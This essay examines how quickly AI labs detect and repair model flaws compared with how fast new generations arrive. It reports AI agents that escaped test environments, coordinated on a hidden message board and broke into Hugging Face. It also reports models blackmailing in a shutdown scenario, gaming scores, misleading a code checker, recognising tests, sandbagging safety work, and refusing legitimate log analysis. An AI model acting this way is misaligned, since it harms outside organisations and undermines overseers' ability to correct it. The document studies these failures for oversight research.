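Outsiders can see when companies release models, but not when they start training them. Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after pretraining, gives some help. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Two models with the same loss may well come from the same pretraining run, although separate runs could also reach the same loss.

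OpenAI and Anthropic both published their models' losses in late 2026. The table combines some of these losses with scores on the AECI, Anthropic's capabilities index. The two companies measure loss on different text, so their losses are not comparable.

| Model | Date | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
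| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | September 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Anthropic internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Anthropic internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |
| OpenAI GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| OpenAI o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
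| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 176.4 |

Fable 5.1 came out two months after Fable 5, and Fable 5.2 came out one month after that. Mythos Preview, from April, had the same loss as Fable 5, and Fable 5.1 had only a slightly lower one. The first large drop in loss came with Fable 5.2, about five months after Mythos Preview. gw estimates a similar gap at OpenAI, five to six months between a model nicknamed Spud, from around March 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra.

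The correction interval is roughly the time between releases minus the time the successor spent in training, if a company uses each model internally for about the same time before releasing it, so that those delays cancel out. Gaps of five to six months between releases and training runs of three to four months give a correction interval of one to three months. With six-week runs, it is about four months. Both estimates are slightly too high because post-training also takes up some of the time between releases.

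Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. gw suggests that OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated research in quick succession. If so, the drop was large because improvements accumulated while new pretrained models were delayed, and it may not mean that generations are now arriving much faster.

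The delay between internal use and release also varies. Anthropic's internal model from August had almost the same loss as Fable 5.2, which was released the following month. In early December, the company was already using its November model but had not released it. Another unreleased model scored 62.8% on a test of how well AI can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview, according to *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 disclosures.

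Not every internal model is a new generation. dprkay notes that two unreleased models in METR's chart have the same dates as public ones, and thinks they are different versions of the same pretrained models. They are only about three weeks of progress away from their public counterparts.

### Updates between generations

A company can improve a model substantially without pretraining a new one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the same pretraining loss, yet the later model scored ten points higher. GPT-4o and o3 had almost equal losses but scored 127 and 149, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better loss than o3 but a lower score. So updating an existing model can improve it more than pretraining a new one would.

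Updates between pretraining runs make it hard to say what a generation is. Suppose the illustrative company also updates its current model every four weeks, and each update takes two weeks of post-training. Training for the next update then starts two weeks after a model's first use, even though the next pretraining run is still 16 weeks away. Counting only newly pretrained models would give a correction interval of 16 weeks, eight times as long as the shortest one.

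An update also inherits more from its predecessor than a newly pretrained model does, because it starts from the predecessor's weights. A tendency to overstate test results, for example, will probably carry over unless the new training removes it. A newly pretrained model could inherit that tendency only through data, code or grading that the old model supplied. But frequent updates let a company deliver a fix within weeks of finding it, and each update is usually a smaller change to check.

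Ord points out that improving the software around a model, such as its tools and instructions, can take seconds, while improving pretraining takes months. He doubts that the quickest improvements could drive an explosion alone, because they affect only a small part of what makes AI better at research. But they can change how a model behaves, so tests that engineers ran on last week's setup may not apply to this week's.

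Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report how long their cycles take, with separate figures for pretraining and reinforcement learning. Anthropic's current disclosures, set out in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, cover how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power, but they don't include cycle times. To calculate these, outsiders would need the dates on which each model started pretraining, started post-training and was first used for work inside the company.

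## Measuring how long it takes to find a flaw

The correction time begins with the time it takes to find a flaw. This delay is hard to measure because companies seldom know when a flaw began, but enough dates are known to estimate it for a few incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 and 2026.

### Tests and audits

A company can look for flaws in a model before its own staff start using it, and so before the correction interval begins. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out a process for reviewing models before internal deployment.

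Internal tests can run for weeks and still miss a serious problem. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of an unreleased research model by 26 June 2026 and continued until 19 July, with a short break. It switched off some safeguards to measure what the model could do, and it didn't run its usual monitors of the model's reasoning. During the tests, the model was breaking out of its test environment, and OpenAI took weeks to understand this.

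Outsiders sometimes test a model before release. METR (2026) evaluated how good Claude Mythos 5.1 was at AI research, using ten business days of access to the model, Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. An evaluation like that could easily miss the flaw in the hypothetical model A, which overstated its test results, because a model can be good at research and still report its results dishonestly.

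Alignment audits look for bad behaviour directly, and outside review of them has taken about ten weeks. On 20 August 2025, Anthropic (2025) sent out the main draft of its first report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and METR published its review 69 days later, on 28 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* 67 days after Anthropic published its August 2026 risk report. They worked only from the report's internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, but it redacted nothing.

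Audits can miss flaws that appear only in certain circumstances. Anthropic acknowledges in its August report that such flaws may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects, and that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Girit, Hariharan and Shor give some support to the second concern in a November 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*. They had AI agents explore 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two apart, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a trap. If a model behaves well only when it recognises an alignment test, testers will see no problem and have little reason to keep looking.

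### Monitoring, users and outside investigators

Monitoring can catch a flaw within minutes if it covers the relevant work. In February 2026 Anthropic listed several ways it monitors its models in use. Staff notice odd behaviour in their daily work, software scans records of coding sessions, and other checks cover proposed code changes and security. Some of these checks run on records afterwards, so the model has already acted by the time anyone sees a warning.

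Gaps in monitoring matter as much as its speed. OpenAI was monitoring most of its internal use of coding agents in summer 2026, but not the hacking tests. It later concluded that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before its models broke into another company. That estimate may be too optimistic for the next incident, because OpenAI had used lessons from this one to improve its monitoring of such behaviour.

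Monitors also have weaknesses that their owners don't know about. METR's *Updates* describes two exercises in which outsiders spent three weeks trying to defeat a company's internal monitoring, one at Anthropic in early 2026 and one at OpenAI that autumn. Both revealed new vulnerabilities. Recent models are also harder to monitor than earlier ones.

Users can find a flaw in days because so many people use the model, but they are less likely to report a flaw they enjoy. They also can't report flaws in a model they never use. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic said in August that it did not plan to release an internal model called Model 2, which appears to be more powerful than its best public model. Only staff and invited outsiders can find flaws in Model 2.

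Outside investigations are slower and often start after someone else has found a problem. METR and Redwood Research published an independent report on OpenAI's incident 37 days after OpenAI realised its models were responsible. Investigators can explain a known flaw well, but they depend on the company for records and may never hear of a flaw the company has missed.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI found one flaw within three days of release. On Thursday 24 April 2025, it began rolling out an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), user feedback and the company's own data had made the problem clear by Sunday. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring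 the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It published a detailed explanation on 2 May.

Discovery took three days from the start of the rollout, full containment about five and a public explanation eight. Before release, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off. The model did well on automatic tests, though none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy, and users in a small trial liked the new version. OpenAI trusted those results over its testers and later said this was "the wrong call".

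The trial was badly suited to finding this flaw because people tend to approve of flattery. OpenAI suspected that one cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The trial used the same kind of rating, so flattery was likely to score well there too.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face in 2026

The next case took much longer. Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the company's systems while looking for answers to test questions. The models were working as agents, meaning each copy used software tools to carry out its own task. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the accompanying technical report.

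| Date in 2026 | Days since first note | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | 0 | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents on a shared internal service |
| Late May | about 14 | Agents get internet access they should not have, and an OpenAI team notices some of this |
| 27 June | 46 | An alert leads staff to the agents' message board, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
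| 5 July | 54 | After an outage, OpenAI opens a security incident and takes the service offline |
| 7 July | 56 | The hacking tests resume |
| 11–13 July | 60–62 | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | 65 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19 July | 68 | An alert at OpenAI starts a wider investigation |
| 20 July | 69 | OpenAI connects its models to the intrusion, tells Hugging Face and takes its first containment measures |
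| 21 July | 70 | OpenAI tells the public |
| 26 August | 106 | OpenAI publishes its full report |

Discovery took about two weeks if it means that somebody at OpenAI saw the agents misbehaving, or 69 days if it means that the company understood what its models had done to Hugging Face. Some of that time was during training, before the correction interval would have begun. OpenAI was using the research model in tests by 26 June, and containment came 24 days later.

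Agents gained administrator access to the internal service on 26 June, and a monitoring tool took only a day to raise an alert. Investigators found the message board, but the people leading the response on 5 July did not know about it or understand how much the agents were communicating. They repaired the service as an ordinary security problem, which happened to erase the messages. The agents had a new message board by 8 July.

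The company already had the information, so a better alarm alone would not have saved those weeks. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on who must respond to a warning and who can stop a run. Staff who receive the most severe alerts should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

Hugging Face detected the break-in with its own monitoring and announced it three days before the alert that set off OpenAI's investigation. Its staff then had to reconstruct about 17,600 logged events. They first tried Anthropic's Claude models, which refused to analyse the logs because the logs contained live attack commands, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The team switched to an open-weight Chinese model running on its own hardware. Fortune (2026) reported that by 29 July, Hugging Face had published a 23-page report, while OpenAI had added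 seven bullet points to its first announcement. OpenAI published its full explanation four weeks later.

### Incidents at Anthropic

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations during testing. It had found the incidents in a later review (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*), which suggests that nobody recognised them when they happened. The models had reached the internet because a third party's test environment was misconfigured.

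The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported a separate incident on 4 August. It had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. Outside testers found this problem themselves, without waiting for the company to report it.

In its risk report of 14 August, 15 days after its first disclosure, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The company was still analysing those incidents as of 31 August, the date of its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

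### A verdict that took 113 days

Outside oversight can also be slow to judge how dangerous a model's abilities are. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling increasingly capable models, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra explains that the version in force since July 2026 has two conditions. Anthropic must see, or expect to see, its models' capabilities improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also plausibly be due to AI automating research, rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

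In its August report, Anthropic judged that the models it had as of 15 July had not reached this threshold. On 5 November, 113 days after that date, METR concluded that it was plausible they had. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models posed a low risk of catastrophe.

| Period in 2026 | Days | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 15 July to 12 August | 28 | Anthropic prepared its report, before METR's access began |
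| 12 August to 29 October | 78 | METR studied Anthropic's data and interviewed staff, and Anthropic published its report on 14 August |
| 29 October to 5 November | 7 | METR finished and published its findings |

METR's investigation took most of the time and covered much more than the threshold. METR's team was small, so a larger one might have finished sooner. But the question itself was also difficult, because a sustained change of pace shows up only after several models, and METR's estimate of 1.9x is too uncertain to distinguish a pace just below 2x from one just above it. Brinsa reports that METR's team was not unanimous about the doubling and that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

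The threshold's wording allows more than one reasonable answer because it covers an expected doubling as well as an observed one, and requires only a plausible link to AI. A company whose best estimate is just under two, as Anthropic's was in August, can honestly report that it has not crossed the threshold even if a reviewer reasonably finds that it may have. By early November, Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, but Cotra concluded that it already had.

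During those 113 days, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 and developed more models for internal use. The company was progressing at 1.9 times the old pace, so while outsiders were settling a question about its July models, it made progress that would previously have taken about seven months.

The same thing had happened in the spring. On 8 May METR published its review of the February risk report, which covered Claude Opus 4.6. By then, Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of the stronger Mythos Preview for more than two months. METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in the original report. It was persuaded by evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. Waiting for that evidence made the review more reliable but less useful for deciding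 what to do with the model.

The outside review of a new model can come even later if the model just misses a report. Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). If a model arrives the day after one report's cut-off date, and the next report and its review take as long as they did in 2026, the outside verdict would come roughly seven to ten months after the model. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, can ask for an external review itself, but *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that it had not done so for the August report.

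### Legal deadlines for reporting incidents

Governments have set much shorter deadlines for companies to report serious incidents. Each deadline period starts when the company learns of the incident, however long ago it happened.

| Rule | Deadline | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | When the developer discovers the incident, or the imminent risk |
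| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | 72 hours | When the developer learns of the incident, or of facts that give it reason to believe one has occurred |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, 2025 version | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | When the company becomes aware that its model was involved |

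The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code, which companies sign voluntarily, specifies how many days they have to make an initial report.

When a deadline starts can matter more than how long it is. If a 15-day rule had applied to the Hugging Face incident, the deadline would have been 4 August counting from 20 July, when OpenAI connected its models to the break-in, but 12 July counting from the alert on 27 June. On 12 July, the agents were still inside Hugging Face's systems. New York's wording gives a company less room to wait for certainty, because facts that support a reasonable belief are enough to start the count.

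These rules also cover only severe cases. California's definition includes catastrophic harm, loss of control of a model resulting in death or injury, and some kinds of model deception that materially increase catastrophic risk. GPT-4o's flattery would not have qualified, and model A's false test reports probably wouldn't either. A company could comply with the law and still pass an ordinary flaw from one generation of models to the next without telling anyone.

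### Flaws that nobody has found

Delays calculated from known cases are too short on average because they leave out flaws that are still undiscovered. Suppose ten flaws begin on the same day, and people find five after 20 days and the other five after a year. Anyone who studies the record after two months will see five flaws and an average delay of 20 days, although the true average is more than six months. The bias is worse for recent models because people have had less time to find their flaws.

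The known cases were also unusually easy to notice. Millions of people used GPT-4o, and OpenAI's agents caused an outage and broke into a company that was monitoring its own systems. People might never notice a model that slightly overstates its results or does careless work on safety research. Anthropic treats this kind of subtle underperformance, spread over many tasks, as a separate risk in its August report.

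Problems with safeguards can last much longer than the incidents above. Anthropic ran 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months with its bioweapon filters off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. This was a gap in protection rather than a flaw in a model, but customers and the public would have had no obvious way to notice it.

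A full count of past incidents would help. In August, the US congressman Casar (2026) wrote to Anthropic to ask how many times in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorised container, the closed environment meant to confine it. In a second letter on 2 September, he complained that the company had not addressed the question. Even a complete answer would cover only the incidents Anthropic had detected. To estimate how many it misses, a company could plant known flaws in test models and record how many its staff find and how long they take.

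## Measuring how long it takes to fix a flaw

After a company finds a flaw, its engineers first reproduce it by triggering it on demand and counting how often it appears. They then look for the cause, choose a remedy, apply it and check that it works in situations they didn't design it for. Finally, someone decides whether to deploy the repaired model. In the invented timeline for model A, which overstated its test results, these steps took 70 of the 100 days of correction time.

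Companies rarely publish dates for every step of a repair, but Anthropic and OpenAI have each described one in enough detail to show what delayed it.

### How Anthropic trained its models not to blackmail

In 2025 Anthropic tested AI models in a fictional scenario where a company planned to shut the model down and the model had evidence that the person in charge was having an affair. Models from across the industry, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, sometimes resorted to blackmail. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) explains how Anthropic fixed this.

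The test already reproduced the behaviour, so the engineers next looked for its cause. Training meant to make the model helpful and harmless might have accidentally rewarded the behaviour, training on other tasks might have had a bad side effect, or the safety training might have had a gap. They came to favour the third explanation, because nearly all the safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, whereas in the test the model was working as an agent with tools. It seems to have fallen back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about badly behaved AI. Better safety data reduced the misbehaviour, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, which counts against the other two explanations.

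Training the model on thousands of examples in which it resisted similar temptations only cut average misbehaviour across three tests from 22% to 15%. When the engineers used examples in which the model also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples brought it to about 1%. They got the same improvement with a twenty-eighth as much data by using conversations in which the model advises a user who faces a dilemma.

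The choice of remedy mattered most in unfamiliar situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained directly on the temptations, almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, which had the broader remedy. The blackmail test alone would have made the narrow remedy look good enough.

Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, six months after Opus 4, though the repair itself may have taken less time. In between, Anthropic released two models with the narrow repair. Even the broader repair did not end the problem. A later follow-up from Anthropic describes agents altering records and hiding a code change in other simulated settings.

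### How OpenAI traced its goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a much more trivial flaw that took months to explain. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" appeared in ChatGPT's answers 175% more often than before. A safety researcher had noticed a few uses of the word and asked colleagues to check. They confirmed the rise, but it didn't look alarming and they did not find the cause.

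Mentions of goblins increased again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found a clue to the cause. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but two-thirds of the goblin mentions, nearly 80 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. Staff then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare training answers that mentioned the creatures with answers that didn't. The reward for sounding nerdy scored answers with the creatures higher in 76% of the datasets they checked.

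The habit had also spread beyond the Nerdy personality. OpenAI included model-written examples in later training, so a habit rewarded in one round could become more common in the next.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered mentions of the creatures out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so it was too late to fix the flaw before that model's training began. When staff tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, they immediately noticed the mentions of goblins, and OpenAI added an instruction telling the model to avoid them.

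Most of the delay came before anyone knew what to fix, and OpenAI would presumably have investigated a dangerous habit sooner. But the case is a rare public example of a company starting to train a successor while still trying to explain a known flaw.

### Four remedies

A company can often limit the harm from a flaw before it understands the cause. The quickest remedies switch users to another model or change the system around the flawed one, while slower remedies change the flawed model itself.

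| Remedy | Time taken | What it changes | What it may leave behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback | About a day for GPT-4o | Which model people use | The cause, and the flawed model's earlier work |
| Filter or standing instruction | Hours for GPT-4o's instruction | What the model is told or what gets through | The model's underlying habit |
| Further training | From days to months | The model's behaviour | Misbehaviour in situations unlike the training examples |
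| Retraining from scratch | Roughly six weeks to four months for the run alone | All the model's weights | Any cause still present in the data or rewards |

A rollback requires an earlier model without the flaw, and it gives up whatever else the new model did better. It also doesn't show engineers what caused the flaw. OpenAI was still working out what had gone wrong when it finished rolling back its flattering version of GPT-4o. It initially thought that several changes, which had each looked beneficial, had together weakened the main reward signal that kept flattery in check.

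A filter checks what goes into or comes out of a model. For model A, the company could write a program that blocks any report that doesn't match the raw test log. Writing it might take an afternoon, and it would protect the code A writes for its successor from this flaw, as long as all of A's work went through the filter. But A would still have the flaw, which could appear in work that has no log to check against. A standing instruction is even easier to remove. OpenAI published a short command that lets Codex users delete the instruction about goblins.

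Further training can change the habit itself. The blackmail case shows that this can work well, but also that a narrow version can easily give misleading results. Retraining from scratch repeats the flaw if the company keeps the data or reward that caused it, and may be unnecessary when the problem began in pretraining. Kutasov and colleagues trained an existing model on documents about how Claude should behave and stories about well-behaved AI, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

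### Automating a repair from one example

Much of the work of fixing a flaw consists of writing examples, training a model on them and testing the result, which AI agents can already do. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes a system that starts from a single example of bad behaviour. One agent guesses what triggered it and writes many similar questions, along with harmless ones that the model should still answer. Another agent trains the model on different mixtures of these examples and adjusts the mixture after each attempt. The system holds back its most unusual questions for testing.

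A3 cut sycophancy in Qwen 2.5, a small open model, from 68% to 42% on an outside test, with little change in general ability. It reduced sycophancy much less in Llama 3.1, which quickly lost other skills during the repair. To prevent this, the agent devoted 85% of the training to ordinary examples, leaving little for the repair.

### Nine agents and a research problem

In an April 2026 experiment, Anthropic gave AI agents the harder job of inventing new methods for weak-to-strong supervision, in which a strong model has to learn from a weaker one that makes mistakes. This problem stands in for people supervising AI that is smarter than they are. A method's score is the share of a performance gap that it recovers, where 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from the correct answers.

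In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had two of their team spend seven days tuning four existing methods, the best of which recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, sharing their findings in a forum, and recovered 97%. The agents' run cost about $18,000.

The agents worked 800 hours in total, about seven times the 112 hours the two researchers would have worked at eight hours a day each. The agents could also submit answers for scoring without limit, which let them tune their methods to the test. The comparison therefore exaggerates how much better they were per hour, but a company trying to fix a flaw before the next training run cares about calendar time, and the agents finished in five days.

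The agents also gamed the score in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. In maths, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. In coding, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, although they were supposed to learn this from the teacher's judgements. Agents also worked out some of the hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Limiting submissions stopped this only when the limit was very strict, such as ten over hundreds of hours. The researchers disqualified the gamed entries they found.

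Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method worked on new kinds of task, recovering 94% of the gap in maths and 47% in coding. The second-best method recovered 75% in maths but made coding performance worse.

Anthropic also tried one of the agents' methods on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, using its normal training systems. The improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. Wen and colleagues suspect that they set the method up badly. They identify it as one that had recovered 78% of the gap on the small models, not 97%, although Anthropic calls it the agents' most effective method in its summary. Five days of successful research on small models had not yet produced a usable improvement for a large one.

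### Ten flaws, each with a score

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) moved from a stand-in problem to actual repairs. The researchers chose ten common flaws, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). For each flaw, they picked a small open model and three to five public tests.

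Four agents surveyed earlier research. Five more, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then tried to repair the model. Each agent read the survey and the scores so far, proposed a method and described it in a short paper before testing it. A separate copy of Claude read the code to check that it followed the rules. The agent then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, another program scored the result, and the agent tried again. Each run lasted up to 48 hours.

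The agents closed 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one for reward hacking, which means exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants. They closed 82% of the gap for deception, between 39% and 79% for the other seven flaws, and only 26% for sycophancy. OpenAI had to roll back GPT-4o because of sycophancy, so even a common, well-studied flaw can be hard to train away.

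For all ten flaws, the top-scoring method also beat the original model on a test the agents had never seen. The selected methods worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and they helped with almost every flaw in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. When agents had only one test to improve on, the repair did not carry over to unseen tests, and Anthropic's narrow training against blackmail had failed in a similar way.

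The agents also beat the best idea from 28 experienced safety researchers, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers had at most eight hours to propose an idea and couldn't revise it, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Starting the agents from the researchers' ideas didn't change the agents' results, whereas vague but varied starting points had helped a lot in the April experiment.

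Agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents resubmitted the same model to try for a lucky score, while a few tried to mislead the program that checked their code. The true rate could be higher, because the monitor relied partly on agents revealing their intentions in their written reasoning.

Another trial was closer to how a company might use this. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, by writing training examples. It tried more than 50 sets of examples and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. The best set had only about 2,400 examples. However, the 65% comes from the same test on which Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the score, so it probably overstates the improvement. The early version also hadn't been through most of Anthropic's safety training, so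 the job was more like replacing part of that training than fixing a flaw that remained after it.

The study did not test whether the repairs would last through extensive further reinforcement learning on other tasks. Kutasov and colleagues found that their own repairs did last, but they tested a smaller set of training tasks. Anthropic also acknowledges that the agents' methods may have damaged abilities the study didn't measure. A later version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), drops "reliably" from the title and says the methods "largely" preserve general ability.

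### What people still had to do

The experiments automated the middle of a repair much more than its beginning or end.

| Repair step | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the flaw | A3 turned one example into many | Chose the flaws and public tests |
| Find the cause | Guessed what triggers a flaw, in A3 | Tested rival explanations in the blackmail case |
| Choose a remedy | Proposed and compared methods | Set the rules |
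| Apply it | Trained small models and wrote examples for one large one | Tried a method on Sonnet 4 |
| Check it in new situations | Ran and scored tests | Chose the unseen tests and looked for cheating |
| Decide whether to deploy | Nothing | Everything |

In the invented timeline, the team takes 25 days to make a fix for model A. If agents did this in 60 hours, the time from finding the flaw to deciding what to do would fall from 70 days to about 48. Explaining the flaw, checking the fix and reaching a decision would take up the rest.

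AI can help with some of those steps too, as Codex did with the goblins. But the agents in the August study looked for whatever raised a score, which they could do without explaining the flaw. Without an explanation, a company can't be sure it has removed the cause from the next model's training.

*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that people are still pivotal in coming up with ideas for new tests, and that current research agents are poor at locating score gaming in a piece of work. For now, people therefore have to do much of the checking. Africa (2026) argues in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* that the main bottleneck is turning a vague worry into a precise question and deciding which questions matter. In March, Africa thought this was unlikely to change within 18 months.

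The August experiments were also fast because the flaws they studied show up quickly. An agent could test a new method every half hour or so because each training run was short and the tests were ready. Chen and colleagues point out that some flaws may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days, and engineers might need many such runs to see whether a repair worked.

### Whether safety research can keep pace

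Lermen (2026) argues in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* that automation will speed up capabilities research much more than alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. Capabilities researchers can measure their progress with coding and maths problems, and a model can't fake being able to solve them. Honesty and willingness to accept correction are harder to define and score. Models can also recognise when they are being tested. Researchers who examined the internal workings of Claude Mythos Preview found signs in 29% of transcripts that it knew it was being tested, although it said so in only about 1%. Alignment researchers also face questions with no agreed answer, such as what a model should do when the people it works for disagree.

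Checking the output could also become a bottleneck. Lermen estimates that 10,000 AI researchers would write about a trillion tokens a day, roughly 10,000 times as much as 1,000 people could read. AI could summarise it, but people would then need to trust that AI. A misaligned system much more capable than people might also resist being rolled back or retrained.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated alignment research could go wrong even if the AIs doing it aren't deliberately sabotaging it. Training AI to produce research that people approve of removes only the errors people notice. Copies of the same model may also miss the same errors, so ten reassuring studies may provide much less evidence than they seem to. In most fields, later work eventually exposes such mistakes, but a company might discover a mistake in alignment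 research only after deploying a dangerous model.

In an April 2025 essay, Carlsmith is more hopeful because much alignment research is testable. He compares it with ordinary science, where researchers run experiments and judge whether the results fit a hypothesis. That judgment is harder than checking whether a score has gone up, but people have a good record of making it. He expects more trouble with conceptual questions, which people can answer only by thinking about them. He proposes automating the testable research first, then using it to improve the methods for checking the rest. Automated researchers could, for example, run thousands of experiments on how to detect deception or how to help people judge work they don't fully understand.

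The 2026 experiments support the first part of this plan by showing that AI can make rapid progress on alignment problems that have good tests. Wen and colleagues say they spent far less time checking the agents' ideas than they would have spent coming up with their own. There is less evidence for the second part. The agents' gaming was often easy to recognise once someone looked. Lermen's worry about models that recognise tests applies even to research that Carlsmith considers testable. In their trial on Opus 4.8, Chen and colleagues took the precaution of rejecting repairs that made the model more likely to notice it was being tested.

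None of these experiments measured how much AI would have sped up capabilities research over the same period, so they can't show whether safety or capabilities research will speed up more. Forecasts and personal experience suggest different answers. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* predicts that most areas of capabilities research will become ten times faster before most areas of safety research do. In *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, a researcher reports getting more help from AI agents than expected and thinks experimental work will benefit more than conceptual work.

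Safety research could also speed up greatly and still fall behind. According to Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), models are becoming better aligned as they become more capable, but not quickly enough to match the higher stakes.

Carlsmith's plan also depends on AI systems doing their best on safety research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #194*, reports that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. Carlsmith warns that an AI system with its own aims might withhold good research or sabotage it. He adds that even if the AI systems are trustworthy, companies may not leave them enough time. For that reason, he still considers the ability to restrain capabilities extremely important.

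## Comparing the time needed with the time available

Faster research shortens the time available to fix a mistake, but it shortens the time needed only where AI can do the work. At some speed, a company that used to have time to spare will no longer have enough. The example below uses invented inputs to calculate that speed for an imaginary company.

### The break-even speed

At the old speed of research, the company spends 16 weeks preparing each model, as in the earlier illustration. If research goes s times as fast, the company's correction interval is 16/s weeks. Correcting a flaw takes the company 10 weeks. AI can speed up the 6 weeks in which engineers reproduce the flaw, write a fix and test it, but not the 4 weeks in which people wait for problems to appear in ordinary use, check the fix themselves and decide what to do.

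If AI doesn't help with the correction, the company runs out of time when s exceeds 1.6, because 16/s is then less than 10. If AI shortens the 6 weeks by the same factor s, correction takes 4 + 6/s weeks and the limit rises to s = 2.5. The table gives all times in weeks, and a minus sign means the correction comes too late.

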